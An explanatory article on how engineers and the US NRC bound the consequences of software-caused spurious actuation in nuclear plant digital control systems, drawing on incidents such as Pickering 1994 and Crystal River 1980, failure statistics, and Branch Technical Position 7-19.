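# Bounding Spurious Operation Caused by Software in Digital Control Systems

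## Reactor control systems and the events they are analysed against

A digital control system reads instruments, computes, and sends commands to equipment such as pumps and valves. Spurious operation, also called spurious actuation, occurs when a control system causes equipment to act without a valid demand or to act wrongly. Software makes this problem harder than it was with older electronics because the same design error can be present in several computers and cause several pieces of equipment to act together. Nuclear regulators and engineers find the likelihood of such an error hard to estimate, so they often bound its consequences instead by showing that the worst unwanted action would leave the plant within limits they have already accepted.

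On 10 December 1994, an unwanted valve opening led to a loss of coolant at the Pickering nuclear station in Ontario. Charlebois, Clarke and colleagues, in *The 1994 Loss of Coolant Incident at Pickering NGS*, traced the accident to a broken rubber diaphragm in a liquid relief valve, which lets water out of the reactor's cooling circuit when the pressure gets too high. The valve failed open and filled the vessel downstream of it. The reactor shut down automatically. When the pressure recovered, two spring-loaded safety valves opened, one of them chattered, and the pounding cracked its inlet pipe. Coolant escaped through the crack and the emergency core cooling system started. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, puts the spill at 185 tonnes and says workers stopped the leak after an hour and a half by closing all the liquid relief valves by hand. Charlebois and colleagues reported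 no abnormal release of radioactivity.

The valve failed mechanically, without any involvement of software. But everything after the first step followed from the valve being open, and much the same would have happened if a computer had held such a valve open by mistake. The likelihood of an unwanted action and the severity of its consequences can therefore be assessed separately. An engineer could have worked out how bad a stuck-open relief valve would be without knowing what would make it stick.

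### From the sensor to the valve

The feedwater system, for example, replaces the water that a plant turns into steam. A sensor measures the water level, and electronics clean up the signal and convert it to binary numbers. A processor compares the measured level with a setpoint, the value it should have, and calculates a correction. A converter turns the correction into a voltage, which drives an actuator, here the motor or air cylinder that moves the feedwater valve. Tao Liu and Zhegang Ma of Idaho National Laboratory describe this chain in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in June 2026.

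Analogue plants had the same chain, but typically with a dedicated circuit for each calculation and direct wiring for each measured quantity. A digital platform runs the calculations for many functions on shared computers, often with the same software modules. A fault in a shared computer can therefore affect equipment that once had no electrical connection to its neighbours. Sharing started early in Canada. The IAEA Bulletin (1985) lists reactor regulation, boiler pressure control and the control of fuelling machines among the functions that computers performed in successive Canadian designs, and describes a scanner that checked 2,000 digital signals 300 times a second.

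Feedwater control has gone wrong this way. Liu and Ma summarise a European review of 25 digital failures in nuclear plants, five of them in feedwater control. In some cases, the software inside a feedwater device contained unverified parameters, the water level swung up and down, and the reactor tripped (shut down automatically).

### Control systems and protection systems

The feedwater controller is a control system, which acts continuously to keep a quantity near its setpoint. A protection system monitors the plant and trips the reactor or starts emergency equipment only when conditions leave the permitted range. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Areva's digital upgrade at the Oconee station in South Carolina included both kinds of function, as well as a layer that managed the actuators shared by operational and safety systems.

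Designers try to keep control systems separate from protection systems. One early reason was the accident at NRX, a Canadian research reactor, where a series of operator errors led to melted fuel and burning hydrogen. NRC staff recorded the lesson as a need for a fast, independent shutdown system, with reactivity control separate from shutdown control. (Reactivity determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away.) American design rules now limit interconnection between control and protection systems so that it does not significantly impair safety.

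Regulators have reviewed digital protection much more closely than digital control. The Oconee upgrade took 142 document submissions before the NRC approved it in January 2010. Feedwater upgrades that the utility Exelon began at four other stations in the 1990s needed only limited approval because they counted as non-safety systems, according to Reuters Events' *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization*. *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, from the American industry association NEI, describes twenty years of such upgrades across most of the fleet, including in turbine and feedwater control. Reviewing control systems less closely makes sense if the main worry is that protection will fail to act, but it makes less sense for spurious operation, because a control system positions the feedwater valve continuously and can move it the wrong way at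 any time.

### Two ways to fail, and the vote between them

Software can fail by not acting when the plant needs it to, or by acting when no action is needed. Under NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance that agency staff use to review digital systems, reviewers assume that a loss of a safety function occurs together with another event, because a failed protection system does no harm until something else goes wrong. They treat a spurious operation as the initiating event itself.

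Liu and Ma reproduce a table of 62 digital failures in American plants from 1990 to 1993, of which 24 were spurious trips or actuations. The table attributes seven of the 24 to software, eight to human interactions, five to hardware, and four to electromagnetic interference, although Liu and Ma write that electromagnetic interference caused most of them. The sample is too old and small to give a rate, and plants are required to report only some kinds of event, but it does show that unwanted action is not an unusual way for a digital system to fail.

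The standard defence against random faults is redundancy. Designers install several copies of a protection channel, called divisions, each with its own sensors and processor, and a voter passes on a command only if enough divisions signal for it. Suppose the divisions fail independently, each with probability q of failing to signal when it should and probability s of signalling falsely over some period. If any two of four divisions can trigger action, the system fails to act only if at least three fail to signal, which has a probability of about 4q³. It acts falsely if at least two signal falsely, which has a probability of about 6s². The table sets both q and s to 1 in 100 for illustration.

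| Signals needed | No action when needed | Action when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |

Making actuation easier reduces the chance of failure to act but raises the chance of unwanted action. Requiring one signal of four instead of two makes failure to act about 400 times less likely and unwanted action nearly 70 times more likely. Moving a setpoint closer to normal operation has the same kind of effect, as does adding a second system that can start the same pump. The voter can also fail in either direction, by blocking a good command or passing a bad one.

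The value of the trade depends on the equipment. It is usually worth making for a reactor trip, because a needless shutdown mostly costs money. This is much less clear for a relief valve, because opening it protects the cooling circuit from excess pressure, but the trouble at Pickering also began with a relief valve opening. The NRC tells its reviewers that some components have more than one safe state, so a designer cannot protect such a component simply by choosing its default position.

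### The defect in every division

The numbers in the table assume that the divisions fail independently. Wear in one division's relay has little bearing on the relays in the others, so random faults rarely coincide. But if all four divisions run the same program, they share any mistake in it. Such a mistake is a latent design defect, an error that stays hidden until some condition triggers it, and all four divisions can fail together when they meet that condition. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The voter cannot protect against it because four identical false signals look the same as a valid demand.

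Redundancy is much less effective if even a small fraction of failures are shared between divisions. If one in every hundred of a division's failures to signal comes from a defect that stops all four divisions from signalling at once, the chance that the two-of-four rule fails to trigger action rises from 1 in 250,000 to roughly 1 in 10,000. Adding a fifth or even a tenth division with the same software would hardly reduce it. A shared defect that produces false signals similarly sets a minimum probability of unwanted action.

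Nobody has a good value for that shared fraction. The NRC holds that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, engineers can neither fully test digital systems nor know all the ways they fail, and that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these common-cause failures are. Operating experience helps only a little. Liu and Ma describe a study by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, of 322 digital events in American plants between 1987 and 2006. Of the 49 events in safety-related systems, 27 involved a defect common to redundant channels. None of these defects made a whole safety system fail, though in one case a flaw in an automatic self-test could have blocked the signal for safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the reactor.

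Common defects therefore appear fairly often, but the bad outcome did not occur in that sample. This may reflect good design, or it may be that plants seldom call on their safety systems and the defects are seldom triggered. The data cannot show which, because a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of demands or running hours. Liu and Ma found that the main industry database does not record demands or hours for software.

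### Events and limits

Working out how bad an unwanted action can get is easier, but it requires a list of events and a standard for judging severity, both of which reactor engineers already have.

A design-basis event is one that a plant must be designed to withstand, and designers analyse it with conservative assumptions. For example, *Accident Analysis* (2009), a set of Canadian course notes, distinguishes a site design earthquake, with a frequency of once in a hundred years, from a design-basis earthquake, which is at least ten times rarer.

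An anticipated operational occurrence is a disturbance that operators should expect at least once in the life of the plant, such as the loss of a feedwater pump. *Reportable events*, a list kept by the Canadian operator Bruce Power, records a similar disturbance, a loss of feed water at Unit 5 on 22 May 2025. A postulated accident is more severe. Nobody expects it to happen at a given plant, but designers assume that it will. The usual example is the break of a large coolant pipe.

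A beyond-design-basis event is one that regulators judged too unlikely to include in the design basis but still want to understand. A pipe break, for example, becomes a beyond-design-basis event if the reactor also fails to shut down. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the designer of CANDU reactors, told NRC staff that it expected a number of fuel channels to fail early in such an accident. The NRC also classifies common-cause failures of digital systems as beyond-design-basis events.

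An acceptance criterion is a limit that the calculated outcome must stay within. The limit may apply to radiation dose, pressure in the cooling circuit or the condition of the fuel. One American rule, for instance, requires the protection system to keep fuel within specified design limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as accidental withdrawal of control rods. The NRC (2010) alerted reactor licensees to one such withdrawal at a plant that was shut down.

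Analyses differ in how pessimistic their assumptions are. A conservative analysis of a lost feedwater pump might start with the reactor slightly above its licensed power and the water at its least favourable level. A best-estimate analysis starts from the power and level at which the plant would actually be running, and gives credit for equipment that the failure does not affect. Pessimistic assumptions can also include a second event. The Canadian notes describe an analysis in which an earthquake follows a loss-of-coolant accident by 24 hours. Under NRC guidance, a best-estimate study of a digital failure that begins with the loss of outside power need not add a second design-basis event. An unwanted action can therefore pass a best-estimate calculation and fail a conservative one.

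### Bounding

Engineers bound an unwanted action by showing that its consequences are no worse than a stated limit, or than those of an event that they have already analysed and the regulator has accepted. Let A be the set of unwanted actions that the control system could command, C(a) the consequence of action a, and L the limit. A risk estimate sums p(a) × C(a) over A, where p(a) is the probability of action a. A bounding argument has to show only that C(a) ≤ L for every a in A. It does not use the probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody can defend a value for them.

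The argument instead depends on A being complete. Suppose a safety report covers one feedwater valve opening fully. If separate controllers drive the valves, and no single fault can affect two of them, that analysis may well bound anything a single controller does. If one computer drives all the valves, A also contains the case in which they all open together, which the existing analysis does not cover. The engineer then has to analyse the larger event or change the hardware so that it cannot happen.

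The list has to include what the equipment can do, but not every possible software error, which would be infeasible. A valve can open, close or stop partway, at different times, whatever fault caused the command. The list is still long when there are many valves and the timing matters, but engineers can draw it up from the plant's equipment without first understanding every fault in the code. The approach therefore also looks promising for learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules.

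Other industries use the same idea. Aircraft designers limit how far and how fast an autopilot can move a control surface, so that the pilot can recover if the autopilot drives it to that limit. Chemical engineers size a relief valve for the flow it would receive if an upstream control valve stuck fully open. They do not need to know why the control valve stuck, but they do need the correct flow through it when fully open, which changes if someone fits a larger valve.

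## How one software fault can operate equipment nobody called for

An engineer listing the unwanted actions needs to understand how a software fault operates equipment, because the mechanism affects how many pumps and valves one fault can reach and whether they will move together. The bounding argument itself does not depend on why the controller went wrong.

Suppose four redundant divisions each measure the water level in a reactor vessel from a difference in pressure and correct the reading for the density of the water, which changes with temperature. All four run the same program, whose density table has a wrong entry for water below 150 °C. This entry is the latent defect. At full power the water is far hotter and the program never uses the entry, so the plant can run for years without any sign of trouble. The trigger comes when the operators cool the reactor down to refuel it. Once the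 water falls below 150 °C, each division uses the wrong density and calculates a level far below the real one. All four signal low level, the voter passes the command on, and emergency pumps start adding water to a vessel that already has enough. In the resulting transient, level and pressure rise, perhaps far enough to open a relief valve.

### Why the divisions go wrong together

Suppose four divisions run the same program, and let D be the set of inputs for which it gives a wrong answer. The divisions all measure the same plant, so their inputs are nearly equal. If D is wide compared with the differences between sensors, all four inputs enter D together. The probability of the unwanted action is then the probability that the plant produces inputs in D, however many divisions there are.

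If D is narrow, a shared defect may actuate only some of the divisions. For example, a defect that shows only when a certain value arrives within a certain few milliseconds may affect one division and not the other three. In their study for the NRC, Liu and Ma summarise draft staff guidance that makes a similar distinction. A flaw in an algorithm can make several systems fail at once, whereas crashes and hangs, which depend on timing, may not spread evenly. Partial actuation can be more awkward for the operators than actuation of every division.

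Software does not wear out. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), in a paper that Liu and Ma cite, treats a failure of this kind as certain once its triggering cause occurs. Chance affects only whether and when the trigger occurs. Years of running without a failure are therefore weak evidence that a program has no such fault if the plant never went near D in that time.

Engineers cannot settle the matter by testing, because even a small device can have too many input sequences to test them all. Twenty on/off inputs have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. A program with memory also responds to the order in which inputs arrive, and there are about 10¹⁸ sequences of three combinations. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 30 million years.

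Some defects originate outside programming. In the European review of 25 digital failures, about 35% of the incidents began in design and 16% in the specification of requirements. The rest began in verification, later modifications, or operation and maintenance. Having two teams write the program separately helps against coding errors, but if the requirement is wrong, both teams will implement it. The NRC therefore lists identical requirements, along with identical copies of software, as a source of common-cause failure. It also lists unidentified dependencies and unintended interactions, which it expects especially where systems share resources.

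### What the equipment shares

In the density example, all four divisions did the same job. Liu and Ma call a fault that spreads among such divisions an internal common-cause failure. A fault can also spread among systems with different jobs, which they call an external common-cause failure. They point out that the external kind is not a common-cause failure in the traditional sense, and that analysts should include it explicitly in their plant models as a dependency.

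Spurious operation tends to be harder to bound when the failure is external. An internal failure that starts every emergency pump produces an action the designers intended, but at the wrong time. A controller that runs feedwater, pressure control and control rods can produce combinations of actions that nobody intended under any circumstances. Designers can limit how much equipment one fault can affect by dividing the functions among separate controllers (segmentation), but those controllers may still share a network or a power supply.

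The European review gives several examples of the effects of sharing. At one plant, a communication hub failed and the standby processor could not take over, so the turbine tripped. In two other cases, overloaded processors blanked the workstation screens, and operators had to transfer to manual control. A workstation fault can also affect many systems, because one screen can send commands to all of them. The review mentions operators who accidentally activated a compressor control display because it was poorly laid out. In another case, plant staff did not discover until years after installation that the relays controlling their emergency diesel generators contained software. Before then, no one would have listed a shared defect in that software as a possible fault.

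Shared maintenance tools also connect parts of a system and are easy to overlook. The NRC will not credit two portions of a system as diverse if they share an engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect both.

When a shared power supply failed at Crystal River 3 in Florida on 26 February 1980, many of the control signals in the reactor's primary circuit went wrong, according to NRC's *Information Notice No.80-10*. The indicated temperature of the coolant returning to the reactor jumped from 557 °F to 570 °F, while the indicated average temperature fell to 570 °F. The false average changed the demand for reactor power, and the control system withdrew control rods. Feedwater flow dropped. A relief valve opened, probably fully, and its circuit latched it open as designed. The latch should have released when the pressure fell, but the loss of one supply voltage prevented that.

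The fault was electrical, not a software defect, but a shared computer with a bad input or calculation could produce the same pattern. Withdrawing rods adds heat, cutting feedwater reduces heat removal, and an open relief valve loses coolant. An analysis of each action alone would miss their combined effect.

A single unwanted action can be serious too. In January 1990 a software error moved a fuelling machine at Unit 4 of the Bruce A station in Ontario, and the reactor lost coolant. These reactors refuel while running, so the fuelling machine clamps onto a channel of hot coolant under pressure, and a movement at the wrong moment can open a leak. An engineer who looked only for faults that affect many pieces of equipment could easily have overlooked the fuelling machine.

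### The forms of wrong output

Full actuation is often the easiest form of spurious operation to analyse. Every pump in the system starts, or a valve travels to the end of its stroke, and the physical size of the equipment limits the effects.

An output can also freeze when the program hangs and the output circuit keeps holding the last value it received. In a protection system this is a failure to act, but in a control system it becomes a wrong action as soon as conditions change. If a feedwater valve stays 80% open while reactor power falls by half, the water level will climb. Designers guard against hangs with a watchdog timer, a device that drives the outputs to a preset position if the program stops signalling that it is running. A watchdog can itself move the equipment by activating when the computer has not failed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists this failure, along with watchdogs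 that fail to activate, in a catalogue of digital failure modes that Liu and Ma reproduce.

Analysing a valve fully open and fully shut does not necessarily bound the effects of oscillation. At Pickering, a chattering valve pounded its inlet pipe, which a valve that opened and stayed open would not have done. The list of unwanted actions therefore has to include repeated movement as well as the two end positions.

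The record also includes slower errors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's list of hardware failures includes outputs that drifted high or low, an output card that failed high, and a communication interruption that lasted 36 seconds. A drifting output may move a valve so gradually that other controllers compensate, and operators see nothing unusual until those controllers reach the limits of their range.

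The density defect belongs to another group, in which the output is wrong only under particular plant conditions. The action may be ordinary in size but dangerous because of its timing. Emergency pumps that start during normal running meet high pressure and may deliver little water, but the same pumps starting into a cold, full vessel could raise its pressure quickly. An analysis that bounds the action only at full power would miss this more dangerous case.

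These catalogues fit protection systems better than control systems. Protection logic mostly either trips or does not, while a control system's output depends on feedback from the plant. Liu and Ma say the Nuclear Energy Agency's scheme is of limited use for control systems. This gap matters because freezing, drifting and oscillation cause most of their harm in feedback control.

### Noticing the fault

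The NRC calls spurious operation "normally self-announcing" because instruments on the affected equipment show it. If a pump starts without a demand, for example, operators in the control room can see the flow. By contrast, a protection channel that can no longer start the pump appears to work until a test or an accident exposes the failure. A defect that needs a particular set of signals may pass every start-up test, but any spurious operation it later causes will still show on the instruments.

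A self-announcing spurious operation can still cause harm, because it is revealed only as it happens. It is also self-announcing only if the fault has not affected the instruments. If one computer both positions a valve and reports its position, it may report the commanded position instead of the actual one.

Delayed action also complicates NRC reviewers' practice of treating a spurious operation as the initiating event. This suits a defect that acts during steady running, but it suits a defect with an unusual trigger less well, because unusual temperatures, pressures and signal sequences are more common when something else has already gone wrong. If one event causes the other, multiplying their probabilities is a mistake, so reviewers could not dismiss the combination just because each event is rare.

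Partial actuation can be worse than no actuation because operators respond to what the panel shows. Suppose a pipe leaks and the emergency cooling system should start two pumps. If neither starts and the panel shows no flow, the operators know what is missing and start the pumps by hand. If one starts but the panel shows both running, the operators see the water level falling despite apparently full cooling. They may conclude that the leak is larger than it is, or that the level reading is wrong, before they doubt the panel. The NRC uses a similar example, in which one division of emergency cooling runs with a false indication of success, to explain why total failure to actuate may not be the limiting case. It asks reviewers to consider both partial and total failure, each with false indications.

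One pump still delivers more water than none. Whether running one pump is worse than running none depends on how much water that pump can deliver and how long the operators take to realize the display is misleading, so an analyst has to calculate both cases.

### The operating record

Liu and Ma's study is the most recent attempt to count digital failures in American plants. Plant operators filed 1,580 event reports with the NRC from 2016 to 2023. Liu and Ma searched these for words such as "software", "microprocessor" and "digital feedwater control", read the 206 reports that matched, and classed 43 as digital failures, 23 in hardware and 20 in software. They attribute 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips in those years, or 5.6%, to digital systems.

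Design and modelling errors caused 45% of the software failures, incorrect logic settings 25%, wrong configurations or setpoints 25%, and inadequate procedures 5%. So at least a quarter of the failures came from values that someone entered into the system rather than from its code, which is one more reason to doubt that careful programming alone would prevent an unwanted action.

The digital share of all reports rose from 1.37% in 2016 to 5.56% in 2023, as digital events increased from five to eight and total reports fell from 364 to 144. These counts are so small that a few plants can create a trend. Three of the eight events in 2023 came from Vogtle 3 in Georgia, a new reactor that was starting up that year. River Bend in Louisiana supplied seven of the 43 digital events over the whole period.

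Turbine control accounted for 21.4% of the events and feedwater control for 19%, compared with 7.1% for reactor protection and 4.8% for the systems that start safety equipment. About two-fifths of the failures therefore arose in control systems that act all the time and that regulators have reviewed less closely. Liu and Ma suggest that these shares are higher because plants digitised these systems first. That is plausible, but the failures are still relevant to spurious operation.

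None of these figures is a count of spurious operations. Liu and Ma list loss of function and output errors as the main failure modes among the 43 events, and the output errors could include unwanted actuations. The number of reactor trips is a poor substitute for such a count, because a trip may be needless or may be the protection system's correct response to a failure of the feedwater controller.

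Liu and Ma also examined 2,104 events from 1997 to 2023 in the database of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. All carried a digital, cyber or instrumentation cause code, and Liu and Ma kept 636 as potential digital failures. Hardware contributed to 489 of these and software to 178, with 31 counted under both. They list spurious operation as a failure mode of processors and servers and describe it as less frequent than complete failure to operate, but they do not say how many cases there were. Processors account for 127 of the 636 events and servers for 27, but those totals cover every failure mode.

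Radiation monitors and plant process computers, which have little to do with moving equipment, account for 53% of the 636 events. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) warn against treating frequency as a measure of risk significance, since many of these systems serve only monitoring or support functions.

The two sets of records also disagree. The industry database should contain more failures because it includes events too minor to report to the NRC, but it lists only two digital failures for 2023, when plants reported eight to the NRC. It also lists seven failures of digital turbine control over 27 years, compared with about nine in only eight years of NRC reports. This comparison assumes that both sources use "turbine control" for the same equipment. Liu and Ma suggest that better design and maintenance may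 explain the low count in 2023, but incomplete reporting or coding of events looks at least as likely.

Earlier reviews used similar methods. Brookhaven National Laboratory searched reports from January 2005 to May 2016 by keyword, found 618 candidates and confirmed 97 as digital. It judged 18 of these to be potential or confirmed common-cause failures. Liu and Ma give two examples from safety systems. At Oconee 2 in 2011, a wrong torque value left containment isolation valves unable to close. At Palo Verde 2 in 2005, a hardware failure in the core protection calculators could have affected several redundant channels. In neither case did software operate equipment without a demand, so the 18 cannot be used as a count of spurious operations either.

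EPRI's review of 322 events found no actual failure of a whole safety system from a common defect. Of those events, 273 occurred in non-safety systems such as turbine and feedwater control, and 77 of the 273 (28%) involved common defects, compared with 55% in the safety-related systems. Liu and Ma nevertheless describe the non-safety systems as more vulnerable. The definitions may explain part of this, because EPRI counted a defect as common if it spanned redundant equipment, so a system with no redundancy could not have one. The difference in outcomes is clearer, because faults in shared power supplies, communication links and poorly designed equipment did cause unplanned power changes on the non-safety side.

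| Review, as Liu and Ma report it | Years | Digital events | Spurious operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 1987–2006 | 322 | no count given |
| NRC contractors | 1990–1993 | 62 | 24 |
| Industry database | 1997–2023 | 636 | named but not counted |
| Brookhaven | 2005–2016 | 97 | no count given |
| European review | 2013–2018 | 25 | no count given |
| Reports to the NRC | 2016–2023 | 43 | no count given |

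The only count is a contractors' table that is more than thirty years old. It attributes 27 of 62 failures to software, but most of these were not spurious actuations. In 15 of them, the software evaluated some plant quantity wrongly or incompletely. The numbers also depend on who classified the events. An NRC review of the same four years found 79 digital events and attributed 15 of them to electromagnetic interference, while the contractors' table attributes only five of its 62 to that cause.

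### What the counts leave out

A record without failures is weak evidence of reliability unless the number of demands is known. If safety systems had responded to 300 demands without a common failure, statisticians could put an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on the chance of failure per demand, with 95% confidence. With 30,000 demands, the limit would be about 1 in 10,000. EPRI found no such failure, but nobody can say whether either limit applies. For spurious operation, the missing figure is the number of hours the equipment was running and could have operated spuriously. Analysts could use the running hours of the pumps and valves attached to failed digital devices, but Liu and Ma point out that this would leave out every device that never failed.

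Liu and Ma also could not assign a cause to 88.5% of the hardware failures or 61.2% of the software failures in the industry database. A breakdown of the rest covers only failures that someone investigated well enough to assign a cause, and these may not be typical. Liu and colleagues consider the results better suited to choosing areas for review than to estimating the probability of any cause. They report no measure of how well reviewers agreed on borderline cases.

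Event data omit some failures and do not record successes. Keyword searches miss reports that use other words, and plants need not report an unwanted valve movement that had no significant effect. American databases also omit foreign events, including the one at Bruce. EPRI noted anecdotal evidence that digital feedwater upgrades had made plants more reliable, but its own data contained only those upgrades' failures.

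Risk studies contain figures for spurious failure. Liu and Ma reproduce values from the studies for Westinghouse's AP600 and AP1000 reactors, in which a group of actuation logic has a failure value of 4.07 × 10⁻³ and a spurious failure value of 2.04 × 10⁻⁵, about 200 times lower. Most of the studies' data came from a requirements document for new reactors, supplemented by vendors' data and plant experience. Such values may be reasonable for electronic parts that fail at random, but they do not estimate how often a plant will meet the conditions that trigger a defect in its software.

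Liu and Ma propose that future failure records name the affected pump or valve and its failure mode, such as opening spuriously, separately from the failure of the digital device. Analysts could then count spurious operations directly and check whether equipment has ever operated in a combination that a plant's bounding analysis left out.

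## The United States rule on spurious operation

A failure rate for shared software defects cannot be estimated from the operating record, and American policy does not rely on one. An owner who asks the NRC to approve an important digital system must assume that such a defect may exist, and then rule it out, protect against it, show that the plant can withstand it, or show that it adds little risk. The NRC's commissioners set this policy in 1993 and widened it in 2023, and agency staff apply it through Branch Technical Position 7-19.

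### From 1969 to Revision 9

The concern predates digital equipment. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, asked manufacturers to search their designs for failures that could disable redundant items in the same way. In 1971 it published the General Design Criteria, the basic legal requirements for reactor designs, and said in the introduction that they were incomplete. Designers had to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection and reactivity control systems, even where no criterion gave specific requirements.

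In April 1993 NRC staff sent the Commissioners SECY-93-087, a policy paper on new reactor designs that dealt partly with common-cause failure in digital equipment. The Commissioners replied on 21 July in a staff requirements memorandum, which gives staff their instructions. They held that these failures were beyond-design-basis events and that engineers should therefore analyse them "on a best-estimate basis".

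The 1993 policy relied mainly on diversity, meaning a second, dissimilar way of doing the job. In August 2022 the staff asked the Commissioners to let applicants also use risk estimates and, in some cases, do without a diverse automatic backup. The Commissioners approved this with edits on 25 May 2023, in the memorandum SRM-SECY-22-0076, and told staff to apply it to applications for any kind of licence. Revision 9 of 7-19, from May 2024, gives reviewers instructions for applying that decision.

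7-19 is part of the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC staff use to judge applications. It is not a regulation, and applicants do not have to comply with it. They do have to identify where their designs and analyses differ from its criteria and explain how their alternative satisfies the regulations.

The binding requirements are more general. NRC lists several as the basis for 7-19. General Design Criterion 22 requires designers to use techniques such as diversity, as far as practical, to prevent loss of the protection function. Criterion 25 requires protection of the fuel against a single malfunction of the reactivity controls. Another regulation makes two industry standards for protection and safety systems, IEEE 279 and IEEE 603, binding on many plants. None of the General Design Criteria quoted in 7-19 sets a limit for unwanted action caused by a design defect in several controllers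 at once.

### One action, two standards

American practice uses the cause of an unwanted action to decide how strict the bounding analysis has to be.

A spurious operation caused by a single failure or malfunction is within the design basis, because the NRC expects such failures during the life of a plant. A failure that cascades still counts as one failure, as when a failed power supply upset several controllers at Crystal River 3. The same spurious operation is beyond the design basis if a latent design defect caused it through a common-cause failure. The analyst may then use realistic assumptions and need not add another initiating event, because the spurious operation already counts as one.

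| Failure | Standing | Assumptions | Other event at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious operation from a single failure | Design basis | Conservative | Depends on the rule for single failures |
| Spurious operation from a shared design defect | Beyond design basis | Realistic or conservative | None |
| Failure to act from a shared design defect | Beyond design basis | Realistic or conservative | Each event in the accident analysis |

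Suppose two controllers run the same program and each drives one feedwater valve. The owner must use conservative assumptions to analyse a failed output card that opens one valve, but may use realistic assumptions for a program defect that opens both, even though that disturbance is larger.

If one controller drives both valves, a single hardware failure might open both. The owner therefore needs the conservative analysis anyway, and it will usually also cover the software defect. So the more lenient treatment matters most where shared software can affect more equipment than any shared hardware can, or can move equipment in ways that a hardware failure cannot.

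The reason for the leniency is open to question. The NRC places these failures beyond the design basis on a judgement about how likely they are, but it accepts that design analysis cannot predict their likelihood, so nobody can check that judgement by calculation.

Ken Scarola of the consultancy Nuclear Automation Engineering defended the classification in comments on Revision 8, the previous version of 7-19. NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19* reproduces his argument that rigorous design makes defects unlikely, and that the unusual conditions needed to trigger the remaining ones are not expected during a plant's life. The first claim looks weak, since EPRI found common defects in more than half of its safety-system events. The second fits the same data better, because none of those defects made a whole safety system fail. The second claim fits control systems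 less well, because they run all the time and go through start-ups, shutdowns and load changes.

### The four points of the 2023 policy

The Commissioners' 2023 memorandum has four points:

1. The applicant must carry out a defence-in-depth and diversity assessment of the plant with its new digital system, and show that it has identified and addressed the vulnerabilities to common-cause failure. The effort should match the risk significance of the system.
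2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure with best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach, or both. An applicant using best-estimate methods must show adequate protection for every event in the plant's accident analysis.
3. The assessment must show that the plant's design reasonably prevents or mitigates each failure, or that the failure is not risk significant. If a failure is risk significant and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate, the applicant must provide a diverse means of dealing with it. This may be automatic or manual, and need not be safety-related equipment if its quality is good enough.
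4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and the same common-cause failure must be unlikely to affect them. An applicant may propose something else if the plant is as safe without them.

None of the four points mentions spurious operation, but they apply to it because the staff regard unwanted action as one of the two effects a common-cause failure can have. The wording fits the other effect, failure to act, better. The second point refers to events already in the accident analysis, whereas a spurious operation may create an event that the analysis does not contain. The fourth calls for controls that let operators actuate safety functions, but after a spurious operation they may need to stop equipment instead.

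The level of assessment depends on what the system does. Reviewers expect a detailed assessment for safety-related systems with important functions, such as reactor trip. They put a non-safety system in a middle category if it can change reactor power directly and its failure could start an accident sequence, as is true of some control systems. A system in the lowest category can avoid a detailed assessment if the owner analyses its failure, including possible spurious operations, and finds that it would not affect a safety function or create a condition the plant could not reasonably mitigate.

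The exemption no longer applies if the system connects to a more important one. Reviewers then judge the connected systems by the standard for the most important of them. Putting a minor control function on a shared network may therefore reduce cabling but require a much larger safety case.

### Four routes for an applicant

An applicant can combine several routes, using one for part of a system and another for the rest.

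An applicant who eliminates the failure from further consideration does not have to calculate its consequences. To do this, the applicant can rely on diversity inside the digital system, exhaustive testing, or another technique that the staff accept. For less important systems, a qualitative argument that failure is sufficiently unlikely may also be enough.

Diversity is a less straightforward protection against spurious operation than against failure to act. If either of two dissimilar controllers can start a pump, a defect that disables one leaves the other available. But a defect that makes either one issue a false start command still starts the pump, and two programs might now contain such a defect. Requiring start commands from both controllers would prevent this, although either one could then block a genuine command. The NRC therefore tells reviewers to check separately that the diversity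 is sufficient to account for spurious operation.

With mitigation, the failure can still happen, but an existing system, a new diverse system, or an operator deals with it. The staff will credit operator action only if it is feasible and reliable and there is enough time for it. The operator's controls also have to connect downstream of the equipment that the defect can affect, so a stop button that sends its signal through the faulty controller would not count.

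An applicant can also leave the failure in place and show that its consequences are acceptable. This is called bounding, and section B.3.3 of 7-19 contains the criteria for it.

The risk-informed route compares two versions of the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. The baseline sets the probability of the common-cause failure to 0, and the other version sets it to 1 or to a conservative lower value that the applicant can justify. The failure is not risk significant if it raises core damage frequency by less than 10⁻⁶ per year and the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity by less than 10⁻⁷ per year. The applicant also has to show enough safety margin and defence in depth. If these criteria are met, standard design, verification and validation are sufficient.

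For failure to act, analysts can avoid estimating an unknown probability by setting it to 1. Suppose a plant needs an emergency system once in 1,000 years, and without that system the rest of the plant fails to prevent core damage one time in 10,000. Assuming that the system never works adds 10⁻⁷ per year to the estimated core damage frequency. This increase is within the limit, so analysts don't need to know how likely the defect is.

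This is harder for spurious operation. An event that starts an accident sequence with frequency f adds f × c to the core damage frequency, where c is the chance that the event leads to core damage. If the unwanted action happened once a year, c would have to be below one in a million; if it happened once in 100 years, below one in 10,000. The criteria in 7-19 use probabilities and do not give a value for f. An applicant would have to choose and defend one, which a bounding argument avoids.

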